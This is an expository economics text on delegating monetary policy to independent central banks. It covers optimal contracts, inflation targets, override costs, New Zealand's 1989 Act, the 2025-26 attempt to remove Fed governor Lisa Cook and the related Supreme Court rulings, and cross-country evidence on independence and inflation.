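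Beetsma and Jensen's *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences* finds that when the banker's preferences are uncertain, the best contract always outperforms the best target, and combining the two outperforms either alone. *Incentive Schemes for Central Bankers under Uncertainty* supports this ranking and attributes it to the larger swings in inflation that a target allows. Neither device corrects the banker's response to shocks, which still varies with his preferences.

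### When wage setters see part of the shock coming

If a fine or a target achieved 3.0, there would be no reason to appoint anyone with biased weights. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* (1997), Berthold Herrendorf and Ben Lockwood questioned the assumption that wage setters know nothing about the shock when they sign contracts, and assumed instead that they learn something about it beforehand.

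Split the shock into two parts, ε = n + u, where n is news that arrives before the wage round and u is a surprise that arrives after it. A government choosing afresh each year would respond to both parts, and unions would expect it to respond to the news. Their forecast becomes

πᵉ = λ(k − n)

The inflation bias now changes from year to year. When unions see a bad year coming (n below zero), they know the government will let prices rise, so they ask for higher wages, and the extra inflation saves no jobs. Output changes by the full amount of n whatever monetary policy does. Walsh's fixed fine removes the constant part of the bias, λk, but inflation still rises and falls with the news, which makes society worse off.

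A banker who puts less weight on output reacts less to the news, which is good, but also less to the surprise, which is bad. If the total variance of 4 is split equally between n and u, the losses are as follows.

| Who sets inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The government, choosing afresh each year | 7.0 |
| A banker with the public's weights and a fixed fine | 6.0 |
| A banker with λ_b = 0.31 and a fixed fine to suit him | 4.47 |
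| A government that could commit | 4.0 |

The fine in the third row is 2λ_b·k, or about 0.62 per point, because this banker's temptation is smaller. The condition for his best weight is Rogoff's, with the variance of the news in place of k². The weight bias now serves to dampen the swings in inflation that a fixed fine cannot affect, since the fine already lowers average inflation without a trade-off.

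A fine that changed with the news would reduce the loss to 4.0 without biased weights. Herrendorf and Lockwood therefore claim that a weight-conservative banker is worth having only if the government can't adjust his instructions to everything wage setters know. Most governments probably can't, since they would have to revise the fine before every wage round, using the same news as unions and firms.

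Svensson found another case in which a government may need Rogoff's weight-conservative banker. If high unemployment tends to persist from one year to the next, the temptation to inflate varies with the state of the economy. A constant inflation target or a constant fine then removes the average bias but not the part that varies. A fine that varies with the state of the economy can remove the whole bias without leaving inflation too variable. A varying target also removes the bias but leaves inflation too variable, so a government that uses one also needs a weight-conservative banker to reach the commitment outcome.

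André and Dai (2026) also find limits to Walsh's result in *How Can Inflation Contracts Discipline Central Bankers When Agents Are Learning*. In their model, firms set prices by looking ahead and the central bank aims for too much output. If people form expectations rationally, an inflation contract only partly solves the time-inconsistency problem, even when it costs the government nothing.

### Why the government would collect the fine

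Walsh himself raised the objection that a government able to commit to a contract with its central bank should also be able to commit to low inflation directly. Once unions have signed wage contracts that assume zero inflation, the government and the banker would both like to waive the fine for inflation.

Walsh answers that institutions are harder to change than policies. A government can cut interest rates quickly, but changing an objective written into the central bank's law requires a public announcement and a vote in the legislature, sometimes with a supermajority. Al-Nowaihi and Levine accept that a government and its banker will sometimes both gain from renegotiating, so the contract alone is not a credible commitment. They argue that it still helps because renegotiation is visible. Wage setters can't easily tell whether a rise in inflation was a deliberate surprise or bad luck, but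 they can see a government abandon a contract, so the government has a reputation to lose. The contract therefore strengthens Barro and Gordon's reputational mechanism but also depends on it.

Chortareas and Miller (2000) show in *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets* that if the government cares about what the contract costs, it chooses a weaker one and part of the inflation bias remains.

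A government can get a similar effect without cutting the governor's pay. Walsh showed in 1993 that a rule to dismiss the banker when inflation passes a critical value can mimic the best contract. The threat of dismissal is easier to believe than the threat of a fine because other people can do the job. The government loses little by firing a banker who has just created a useful inflation surprise, and it gains from the next banker's caution.

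### Overruling the banker at a cost

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, keeps Rogoff's conservative banker but lets the government dismiss or overrule him if it accepts a penalty, such as a public row, a vote in parliament or a fall in the currency. If the penalty is large enough, the government leaves him alone in ordinary years, and he holds inflation down. In a severe recession, the government would rather accept the penalty than keep his policy.

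For example, suppose that λ and k are still 1 and that the shock is zero in eight years out of ten. In one year out of ten it raises output by 4.47 per cent, and in one year out of ten it lowers output by the same amount, so the variance is still 4. The banker cares only about inflation and always sets it to zero. Overruling him adds 0.7 to the government's loss.

When the government overrules the central banker, it sets the inflation it prefers, (πᵉ + 1 − ε)/2. If wage setters expect it to overrule him only after large shocks, their inflation forecast satisfies πᵉ = 0.1(πᵉ + 1), which gives about 0.11 per cent.

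| Shock | Probability | Loss if the banker decides | Loss if the government decides | Gain from overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Output up 4.47 | 0.1 | 11.30 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Output down 4.47 | 0.1 | 31.17 | 15.59 | 15.59 |

The gain exceeds 0.7 only in the two rare cases, as forecast. Society's expected loss is 3.11, or 3.25 including the cost of overruling. It is 5.0 with the same banker and no override, and 3.47 with Rogoff's best banker. The override does well here because the shocks are rare and large. Rogoff's banker offsets the same fraction of every shock, while the override leaves the calm years to a banker who resists inflation completely.

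In Lohmann's own model the government never has to overrule the banker. Debelle and Fischer explain that the threat is enough, because a banker who wants to keep control of policy gives way just far enough that overruling him is not worthwhile. In the example, a bad shock would lead the government to choose inflation of 2.79 per cent. The banker can stop at 2.20, since the remaining difference is worth exactly 0.7 to the government. Society's loss is again 3.25, although no override takes place. The power to overrule a central bank can therefore affect policy even if the government has not used it for thirty years.

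The cost of overruling the banker must not be too low. If it were 0.5 in the example, the government would overrule him in calm years too. Even at 0.7, a second outcome is possible. If wage setters expect the government to overrule him every year, they expect inflation of 1 per cent. In a calm year the government then gains 2.0 by overruling him, which exceeds the cost, so it does, and the forecast is again right. The loss is 4.0 plus the 0.7 cost, which is worse than with no central bank independence. Only a cost above 2.0 rules this out, and the loss with this banker is then a little over 3.5, slightly worse than under Rogoff's best banker. A more moderate banker would do better with a cost that high, but the government would have to make the override hard to use and persuade wage setters that it is.

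### New Zealand's 1989 Act

New Zealand's central bank reform included versions of all these devices. Parliament passed the Reserve Bank Act, which took effect on 1 February 1990, with the support of both major parties. The previous law, from 1964, had required the bank to pursue economic growth, social welfare, production, trade, full employment and stable prices. The new Act made a stable general price level the primary function of monetary policy.

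Under the Act, the Finance Minister and the Governor agree on a target in writing and publish it. The Policy Target Agreements of the early 1990s defined price stability as a rise in the consumer price index of 0 to 2 per cent a year. They also listed the events that would justify missing the target:

- changes in import and export prices that come from abroad
- changes in indirect taxes and government levies
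- a natural disaster
- a major loss of livestock to disease

All of these are supply shocks, to which a banker should respond by letting inflation move. Listing them in advance gave the agreements some of the flexibility that a fixed fine lacks. It also guarded against a government inventing an emergency, because anyone could check whether a listed event, such as an outbreak of cattle disease, had happened.

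The Act makes the Governor alone responsible for monetary policy, whereas in the United States a committee decides. He can lose his job for missing the target. The government can change the target or override it, but only in public, so voters and wage setters would know. Walsh considered the Policy Target Agreement close to an employment contract. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the Governor has instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means, but not goal independence, the freedom to choose the objective.

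Walsh gives a reason for not letting the bank choose its own target. Rogoff showed that society gains by appointing someone more averse to inflation than it is. By the same reasoning, that person would gain by handing policy to someone even more averse to it, and so on. A central banker who can choose how his own performance is measured would therefore end up choosing a measure that gives no weight to employment, however much the public cares about jobs. Walsh thought this might explain why so many central bankers were asking for a mandate confined to inflation.

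The early results were mixed. In the bank's survey of expectations, people lowered their forecasts of inflation only after inflation had fallen. Svensson found that markets did not believe the target until mid-1992, when the bank had kept inflation within the range for more than six months. This suggests that the Act alone did not make the promise credible. Walsh also cites a study by Michael Hutchison, which found that the gap between the public's forecasts and the bank's own narrowed after the Act passed. This fits the view that the law helped.

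In 1995 the bank expected consumer prices to rise by more than 3 per cent. It argued that "underlying" inflation, a measure it calculated itself, would peak at 1.9 per cent and so stay within the range. Critics saw this as a way round the Act. A banker who faces dismissal for missing an inflation target has a strong reason to change how inflation is measured, so the contract works well only if someone independent of the bank measures it.

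### Inflation targeting since

Other countries copied the target more readily than the dismissal clause. Canada adopted inflation targeting in 1991, the United Kingdom in 1992, and Sweden and Australia in 1993 (Persson and Tabellini 2024, *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*). The typical target soon became 2 per cent, often with a margin of 1 percentage point on either side. Britain at first had a target without an independent bank. The government set a range of 1 to 4 per cent and published the minutes of the Chancellor's meetings with the Governor, without changing the law.

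The Maastricht Treaty, by contrast, forbade the planned European Central Bank to take instructions from governments and made price stability its primary objective, but it did not define price stability or provide a clear way to hold the bank to it. Walsh argued that the European reforms concentrated on keeping politicians out of monetary policy and did little to make sure that the bank would weigh jobs against prices as the public does.

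Svensson's optimal target is set below the inflation rate the government wants, to offset the temptation to inflate, so inflation would exceed it year after year. Governments present 2 per cent as the rate they want, and in the decades before the recent surge, inflation in many rich countries stayed close to it. The success of targeting therefore does not confirm his mechanism. Woodford, in *Inflation Targeting and Optimal Monetary Policy*, points out that central banks all over the world put more emphasis on controlling inflation in those years, with or without a target. He thinks having an explicit target matters more than whether the target is for inflation.

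Targets are also harder to enforce than the model suggests. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, notes that interest rates take a year and a half to two years to affect inflation, so a bank that misses its target can blame events in the meantime. He proposed judging a central bank by its published forecast instead. If the two-year forecast is above the target, the bank should already be raising rates, and the public can see at once whether it is.

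Persson and Tabellini, who extended Walsh's contract in 1993, returned to the subject after a decade of near-zero interest rates and then a burst of high inflation. They account for the risk that rates will hit zero and leave the central bank unable to support demand. Higher expected inflation helps then because it makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. In their realistic version of the best contract, the target is therefore above the socially best rate of inflation, the opposite of Svensson's result, and it applies only when interest rates are above zero. The penalties for overshooting and undershooting it may also differ. Persson and Tabellini do not think this calls for large changes to existing targets. They are more concerned about accountability for inflation, and consider designing better ways to enforce it at least as important as finding the best policy rule.

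## What keeps an independent central bank independent

Rogoff's conservative banker, Walsh's fine and Svensson's low target reduce inflation only if wage setters believe the government will leave them in place. Once unions have signed wage contracts that assume low inflation, the government would gain by dismissing the banker, cancelling the fine or raising the target. Central bank laws are meant to make these steps slow or difficult. The US Federal Reserve Act, which Congress passed in 1913 and revised in 1933 and 1935, contains most of the usual protections.

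### Five protections and the pressures they resist

A president who cannot give orders to a central bank can still try to appoint people who will do what the president wants. Long, staggered terms slow this down. The president appoints the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors to 14-year terms, with the Senate's approval. One term ends every two years, so a president who fills only the seats whose terms expire appoints two governors in four years and has a majority only late in a second term.

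Long terms also give governors a reason to protect a reputation for low inflation. A governor with ten years left in office has more to lose from the public's distrust than a cabinet that expects to lose the next election. The governor also won't need the president to reappoint him soon.

However, governors often leave early, which gives a president more seats to fill. Lisa Cook, the governor at the centre of the events below, joined the Board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. The chair's term is also only four years, so nearly every president gets to choose one. But the Board has only seven of the 12 votes on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. The other five belong to the presidents of regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own. Four friendly governors would give a president only a third of the votes.

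Long terms protect Federal Reserve governors only if the president can't end them at will. US law lets him remove a governor only "for cause", so he can't dismiss one for refusing to cut rates. Most of the benefit comes from how this protection affects governors' votes while they are in office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court explained that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, the threat would weigh on governors when they voted.

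A legislature can also pressure officials by cutting their staff and salaries until policy changes. The Federal Reserve avoids this because it sets its own budget and doesn't need money from Congress. Most agencies lack this protection. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about other agencies, the Supreme Court majority argued that shielding officials from the president often just makes them more obedient to Congress.

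A fourth protection, a ban on lending to the government, is meant to stop governments from paying for their spending with new money. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. A central bank that has to buy whatever bonds the treasury issues also loses control of interest rates, because it must create more money whenever the government borrows. *Central Bank Independence*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, argues that the US ban is easy to evade, because the treasury can sell its bonds to private investors and the central bank can then buy them. During the Second World War the ban did little to restrain US deficits, which reached a quarter of national output.

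Finally, many countries let the central bank choose its instruments but not its goal. If the goal is in a law or a published agreement, as in New Zealand, a government that wants more inflation has to say so openly, and unions can allow for it in their next contracts. The arrangement also stops the bank from choosing a goal that ignores jobs. This protection is looser in the United States, where Congress asks for both high employment and stable prices, but the Federal Reserve itself decided that stable prices meant inflation of 2 per cent.

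### The objection that delegation only moves the problem

All five protections are laws, and governments can change laws or look for ways around them. Bennett McCallum, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). A government that cannot commit to low inflation has the same difficulty committing to leave its central bank alone. Contracts between the two, he wrote, "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. A government that would inflate if it set interest rates itself would also dismiss a banker who refused to inflate.

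Henrik Jensen took up this problem in 1997 by giving the government a cost of taking its authority back. The running example (λ = k = 1) shows why the size of the cost matters. Leave shocks aside, and let the banker deliver the inflation that wage setters expect, πᵉ. The government's loss is then πᵉ² + 1. If it takes the decision back after unions have signed their contracts, it chooses inflation of (πᵉ + 1)/2, and its loss is (πᵉ + 1)²/2. Its gain from taking over is the difference:

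(1 − πᵉ)²/2

The government leaves the banker alone if taking over would cost it at least as much as it would gain. If that cost is C, the lowest inflation that wage setters can believe in is 1 − √(2C), for C up to 0.5.

| Cost of taking the decision back | Lowest believable inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
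| 0.5 or more | 0 | 1.00 |

McCallum's objection applies to the top row, where the government can take the decision back without penalty and delegation achieves nothing. But partial protection still helps. A penalty of 0.125 for taking the decision back, a quarter of what full credibility requires, removes half of the inflation bias.

The deterrent to dismissing the banker also has to be strong enough for bad years, when the government has most to gain from doing so. In a calm year, dismissing Rogoff's best banker (λ_b = 0.53) would reduce the government's loss by 0.11. After an oil shock that would lower output by 2 per cent, it would reduce the loss by 0.59. For a banker who cares only about inflation, the reductions would be 0.5 in the calm year and 4.5 after the shock. This weakens Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's suggestion that a sterner banker can make up for weak legal protection, because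 a government has more reason to dismiss a sterner banker.

Walsh's point that laws are harder to change than interest rates also partly answers McCallum's objection. If repealing a central bank law takes longer than a wage contract lasts, unions will have raised their wage demands before the new policy starts, and the government will get more inflation without extra jobs. Dismissing a banker is much quicker than changing the law, so the rules on dismissal matter most.

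McCallum, in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, also argued that a central bank left to itself need not inflate. He said that average inflation and the response to shocks are separate choices, so a bank can respond flexibly to recessions and still keep prices stable on average. If he is right, a central bank needs protection from politicians more than it needs a governor who is especially averse to inflation. In the one-year model, though, a banker who shares the public's aims still inflates. A long term in office could give him a reason not to.

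### Who defends the central bank

Adam Posen, writing in the 1990s, doubted that laws alone could protect a central bank. He argued that independence lasts only where a politically influential group wants low inflation and will defend the bank against politicians who don't. He had in mind the financial sector. Banks that lend at fixed interest rates lose money when inflation is higher than they expected, so they have a reason to support a central bank that prevents it. On this view, a country where such supporters are strong may hardly need a law protecting the bank.

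The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* also argues that legal independence predicts little about what central banks do, and that price stability seems to depend on the priority a society gives it. Germany fits this account. Debelle and Fischer note that the Bundesbank, the German central bank, presided over two big recessions between 1980 and the mid-1990s to keep inflation low, though they doubt that other countries should copy this. The Bundesbank kept its independence throughout, even though that independence rested on an ordinary law that a parliamentary majority could have changed.

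Support from finance can also hurt a central bank. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, and private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors. President Andrew Jackson could not control it, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend its charter, saying that the bank made the rich richer at the expense of farmers and labourers. He easily won re-election, and the bank lost its charter. Congress did not create another central bank for almost 80 years, during which the country went through five major financial panics.

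The Second Bank's rules prevented Jackson from running it but could not make voters support it. Posen was therefore right that a central bank needs political support, but that support has to come from more than bankers. It probably also helps if people know why central banks are independent. McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, complained that the media widely discussed the Federal Reserve's independence but hardly ever explained the reasons for it.

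Laws and supporters can also strengthen each other. If the law forbids dismissal without cause, investors, former officials and opposition politicians can object to a clear breach. The dismissed official also has grounds to sue, which gives the objections time to have an effect. Without the rule, a dismissal over interest rates would look like any other change of staff. Events in the United States since 2025 have tested both the law and the supporters.

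### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In 2025 President Donald Trump repeatedly pressed the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, but its chair, Jerome Powell, would not cut them as far or as fast as Trump wanted.

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before she joined the Board, Cook had taken out loans on homes in Michigan and Georgia two weeks apart, and Pulte alleged that she had claimed both as her principal residence to get better terms. Less than half an hour after the letter appeared, Trump wrote on social media that she must resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal. No president before him had tried to remove a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

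Cook denied the allegations and sued. In September a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to keep her in office while the case continued, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order. The administration then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it.

The administration also investigated whether Powell had made misleading statements to Congress. The ABA Journal reports that Powell and Cook denied wrongdoing and accused Trump of trying to take control of monetary policy. The investigation ended without Powell's removal, and he remained chair until Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, took over in May 2026.

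Neither case was officially about interest rates. The government accepted in court that the law forbids dismissing a governor over policy, so a president who wants to remove one has to find another reason. The charge against Cook might still have been true. The Supreme Court said it could not judge the facts because nobody had submitted even the mortgage documents.

### Two rulings on one day

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In 2025 Trump had dismissed its two Democratic appointees, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, none of which he had claimed.

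In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court ruled for Trump, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency that enforces the law against private parties exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be free to dismiss the people who run it. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on to protect the heads of other agencies from dismissal. The reasoning covers most regulators, and would presumably cover a new one for AI. The majority left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling.

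In *Trump v. Cook* the Supreme Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit continued. Roberts wrote this opinion too. The government argued that courts could not review the president's decision about what counts as cause, and that if they could, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. It also argued that courts could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit, even if the dismissal turned out to be illegal. The majority rejected all three arguments because accepting any of them would in effect have let presidents dismiss governors at will.

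The majority did not fully define "cause". It rejected Cook's narrow definition, which covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. It asked for a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Courts should ask whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement.

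The ruling rests on procedure. Before dismissing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, give her a way to respond and set a deadline for her answer. The exchange can be entirely in writing. Trump's social media post did not meet this standard, but he may try again if he follows the procedure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, stressed that the Court had not decided whether Trump could lawfully remove Cook.

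The Federal Reserve's legal position is stronger than the close vote suggests. Of the four dissenters, only Clarence Thomas argued that the Constitution lets presidents dismiss governors at will. Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have let the dismissal take effect for the time being because they thought the lower courts had made legal errors. Amy Coney Barrett agreed about the errors and objected that the majority had settled the constitutional question, which the government had not raised. She also saw a serious tension between the two rulings.

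The majority justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by arguing that the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, also operated outside the president's control. Thomas replied that neither bank officially set monetary policy or regulated other banks. The majority conceded that the Federal Reserve is much more powerful, but thought it served the same principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy. It added that it was not endorsing any new regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that had little to do with monetary policy.

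Kavanaugh also gave a practical reason, warning that even temporary uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. Ketanji Brown Jackson, also in the majority, cited former Treasury secretaries who had filed a brief supporting Cook. Posen's argument helps to explain this outcome, since the Federal Reserve had influential defenders and the justices took the likely economic damage seriously. Historical precedent does not fully explain it, since Barrett and Thomas found the precedent weak.

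In the model's terms, the most valuable part of the ruling is that courts can keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. Trump tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025, and more than a year later she was still voting on interest rates. A president who wants lower rates before an election gains little from a dismissal that takes effect after it. If courts could only award back pay later, as the government had argued, even an illegal dismissal would have changed policy at once.

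The Fed's protection depends on how courts treat the next attempt to remove a governor. Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, called the decision a crucial blow to Trump's pressure campaign. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) emphasised that the decision was narrow, since a president who establishes cause more carefully may still succeed. Trump promised to take "appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. In late October 2026, Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision* reported that officials had scheduled a White House hearing for early November on the allegations against Governor Lisa Cook.

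### A chair chosen by a president who wants low rates

None of the five protections controls whom the president chooses. Rogoff assumed that a government would appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because the government would be better off on average. A president who wants low rates soon may instead follow the ally principle and choose someone who shares his aims, or who cares even less about inflation than the public does.

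If the wrong person is appointed, the protections keep that person in office. With shocks of the size used earlier (σ² = 4), society's expected loss is 5.33 under a banker who weighs output one and a half times as heavily as the public does (λ_b = 1.5). The loss is 4.0 when a government that shares the public's aims sets policy itself, and 3.47 under the best banker in Rogoff's model.

Warsh's first five months do not fit this fear neatly. In September 2026 the committee he leads raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 per cent. On 28 October it voted 10 to 2 to leave the rate there. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, voted for another increase. The decision came six days before the midterm elections (Gioino 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

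Warsh acknowledged that inflation had been above target for close to six years and promised that the committee would "deliver price stability" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). But he also said that most of his colleagues did not think the economy was running too hot, and that he saw no need to "throw sand in the gears" (Geo News, *Fed keeps rates unchanged as strong growth and stubborn inflation complicate outlook*, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration still trusted Warsh to find the right balance. Analysts at Standard Chartered interpreted Warsh's remarks as leaning against further rate increases in the near future (The Business Times, *After Fed's expected hold on rates, Warsh paints sanguine picture*).

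The September increase shows that appointing the chair does not give a president control of interest rates. It is weaker evidence of Warsh's own preferences, because he has one vote out of 12 and a chair who wanted lower rates might still support an increase that most of his colleagues favoured. Before the October meeting, investors sharply cut their bets on another increase after two other committee members, John Williams and Philip Jefferson, said that the September increase had given the committee more time.

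Economic conditions also made September a fairly easy test. The war with Iran had pushed up energy prices, but growth was strong and unemployment was lower than a year earlier. Even an official who cared as much about jobs as the public does could have voted for higher rates. A harder test would be a jump in energy prices while unemployment was rising. In the model, that is when the president gains most from overruling the central bank or dismissing its officials.

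Cook's vote in October is somewhat better evidence that the protections work. In her first dissent on interest rates, she voted for the increase, against the president's wishes, days before the White House hearing on her case. The court order that keeps her in office may have made that vote easier. Her term runs until 2038, so if a second attempt to remove her succeeds, Trump could nominate someone to a seat with about 11 years left.

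## Whether independence lowers inflation, and at what cost

If Rogoff's model is right, a country that protects a conservative central banker will have lower average inflation, the same average output, and deeper recessions after bad shocks. Economists began testing this on groups of countries in the 1980s. Most of the evidence concerns whether countries have less inflation when politicians do not control the central bank. People often confuse this with the claim that independent central bankers dislike inflation more than the public does, as Rogoff recommended. Protection from political pressure could be enough to lower inflation even if central bankers dislike it no more than the public does.

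### Turning a central bank law into a number

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, devised the scoring system that most later researchers have built on. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored each law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria and combined the scores into one number.

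| Part of the law | Weight | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A term of over eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal | A term of under four years, appointment by one or two ministers, dismissal at the government's will |
| Who makes policy | 0.15 | The bank decides alone and has the last word on its legal objectives | The bank has no say |
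| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices come first, and the bank prevails if other government aims conflict with them | Stable prices are not among the stated aims |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | A ban | No limits |

A law that lists both stable prices and full employment as goals, as US law does, scores 0.4 for its objectives. Overall scores for the 1980s were 0.69 for West Germany, 0.64 for Switzerland, 0.48 for the United States, 0.27 for the United Kingdom and 0.18 for Japan.

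Argentina scored 0.40 for legal independence in the same decade, well above the United Kingdom, yet its prices more than quadrupled in an average year. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. A legal index doesn't capture this because it scores only the text of the law.

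Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, while no industrial country averaged more than 0.2, or one every five years. But low turnover need not mean independence, since a governor who does as he is told may keep his job for decades. Iceland had the lowest turnover of the industrial countries and the highest inflation. For a third measure, they asked specialists how 23 central banks worked in practice. The three measures were barely correlated, so a country's rank depends heavily on which one a researcher picks.

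Romelli (2022), in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, widened the legal index to 42 criteria in six groups, adding criteria on the bank's own finances and its duty to report. He weighted the groups equally, so rules on lending to the government count for a sixth of the total instead of half. He also rescored each law whenever it changed. Between 1972 and 2017, 154 countries changed their central bank laws 2,490 times, but only 286 of these changes altered the score.

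Some of the scoring is debatable. A central bank that also supervises commercial banks gets a lower mark, so several countries appeared to lose independence after 2008 because their governments had given the central bank this extra role. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund have since built another index from the Fund's database of laws, in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (2024). Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, find that the legal indices score some central banks very differently, although most of the indices derive from the 1992 one.

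### Lower inflation in rich countries

The best-known comparison, Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), covers only 16 countries, all in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. It found that politically controlled central banks were more likely to produce high and variable inflation. It found little sign that political control affected the average level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Textbooks still reproduce its chart, which uses average inflation from 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

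Cukierman and colleagues confirmed the link between independence and lower inflation for industrial countries in a larger sample of 79 observations, each covering one country for roughly a decade. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that a country with 7 per cent inflation and the United Kingdom's legal independence score would have had about 4 per cent inflation with West Germany's score.

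In developing countries, the legal score did not explain inflation, but the turnover of governors did. If a country with 10 per cent inflation changed its governor every year instead of every five years, the estimate implies that inflation would be about 46 per cent. Some of this effect arises because governors lose their jobs when inflation is high. Cukierman and colleagues looked at the order of events and found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation predicted higher turnover, so each seems to increase the other.

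In 1991, Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini used the term "free lunch" for an arrangement that lowers inflation and has no drawbacks. Kovner still describes the evidence this way in Econ Focus, writing that independence is associated with lower inflation and no worse output or employment.

### The cost in recessions

In Rogoff's model, a conservative central banker steadies inflation by letting output vary more. Debelle and Fischer looked for this trade-off in data from 1960 to 1992 and found the opposite. Countries with steadier inflation also tended to have steadier growth, although the link was no longer statistically significant when they left out Greece.

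This does not refute the model, which compares two bankers facing the same shocks. Real countries face different shocks, and a country with larger ones will probably have larger swings in both inflation and output. Debelle and Fischer also suspected that countries with independent central banks have more capable central bank staff and more disciplined governments, which cause fewer shocks.

When they looked only at recessions, however, they found that countries with more independent central banks lost more output on average. This held after they controlled for the starting inflation rate and differences in labour markets. Adam Posen found the same pattern in separate work in 1993. West Germany and the United States are examples of it.

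| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, 1960 to early 1990s (per cent a quarter) | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Average growth (per cent a quarter) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Variance of inflation | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Variance of growth | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| Output lost while reducing inflation in the early 1980s (per cent of GDP) | 16.2 | 21.2 |
| Fall in inflation over that period (percentage points) | 8.83 | 5.95 |
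| Output lost per point of inflation removed | 1.83 | 3.56 |

Germany grew as fast as the United States with less inflation, which fits the view that independence lowers inflation without hurting the economy. But its growth was more variable, and in the early 1980s it lost almost twice as much output as the United States did for each point of inflation removed. Both results fit Rogoff's model, in which the central banker is more averse to inflation than society is.

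They are also evidence against the idea that a trusted central bank can reduce inflation without many job losses. If German unions had believed the Bundesbank, they would have accepted smaller raises as soon as it announced tighter policy, and fewer people would have lost their jobs. Debelle and Fischer concluded that investors believed the Bundesbank but wage setters did not, so it had to prove its toughness again in each recession. They had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

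### Whether inflation would have been low anyway

A public that hates inflation may both elect governments that avoid it and support a law that protects the central bank, so independence and low inflation could go together even if the law had no effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* makes this criticism of the early studies, arguing that they captured only the proximate reason for low inflation. It also notes that they mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates. Until the early 1970s most rich countries tied their currencies to the dollar, which left their central banks little room to choose their own inflation rate, whatever the law allowed.

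Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron tested other explanations in 1997. Some countries have more reason to inflate than others. A government with large debts gains more from inflation, while a country that imports much of what it buys gains less, because its currency falls and import prices rise quickly. According to Romelli, independence no longer had an effect once Campillo and Miron allowed for trade, political instability, and past debt and inflation. Allowing for past inflation may be too strict, though. If an independent bank had already lowered inflation in earlier years, that success would be counted as part of the country's history instead of as an effect of independence.

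Posen's alternative explanation was the financial sector, whose support he thought a central bank needed to stay independent. He scored countries on how likely their banks were to strongly oppose inflation and how easily they could influence politicians. The score predicted both low inflation and an independent central bank, and once he included it, central bank independence explained no further difference in inflation. His test has the same main weakness as the studies he criticised, since it compares a small number of rich countries using scores that depend on the researcher's judgement.

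Robert Hall credited Germany's low inflation to its wage bargaining as much as to the Bundesbank, because one large union, IG Metall, set the pattern for other industries. When Thomas Havrilesky and James Granato added measures of union power to a comparison of countries, none helped explain inflation.

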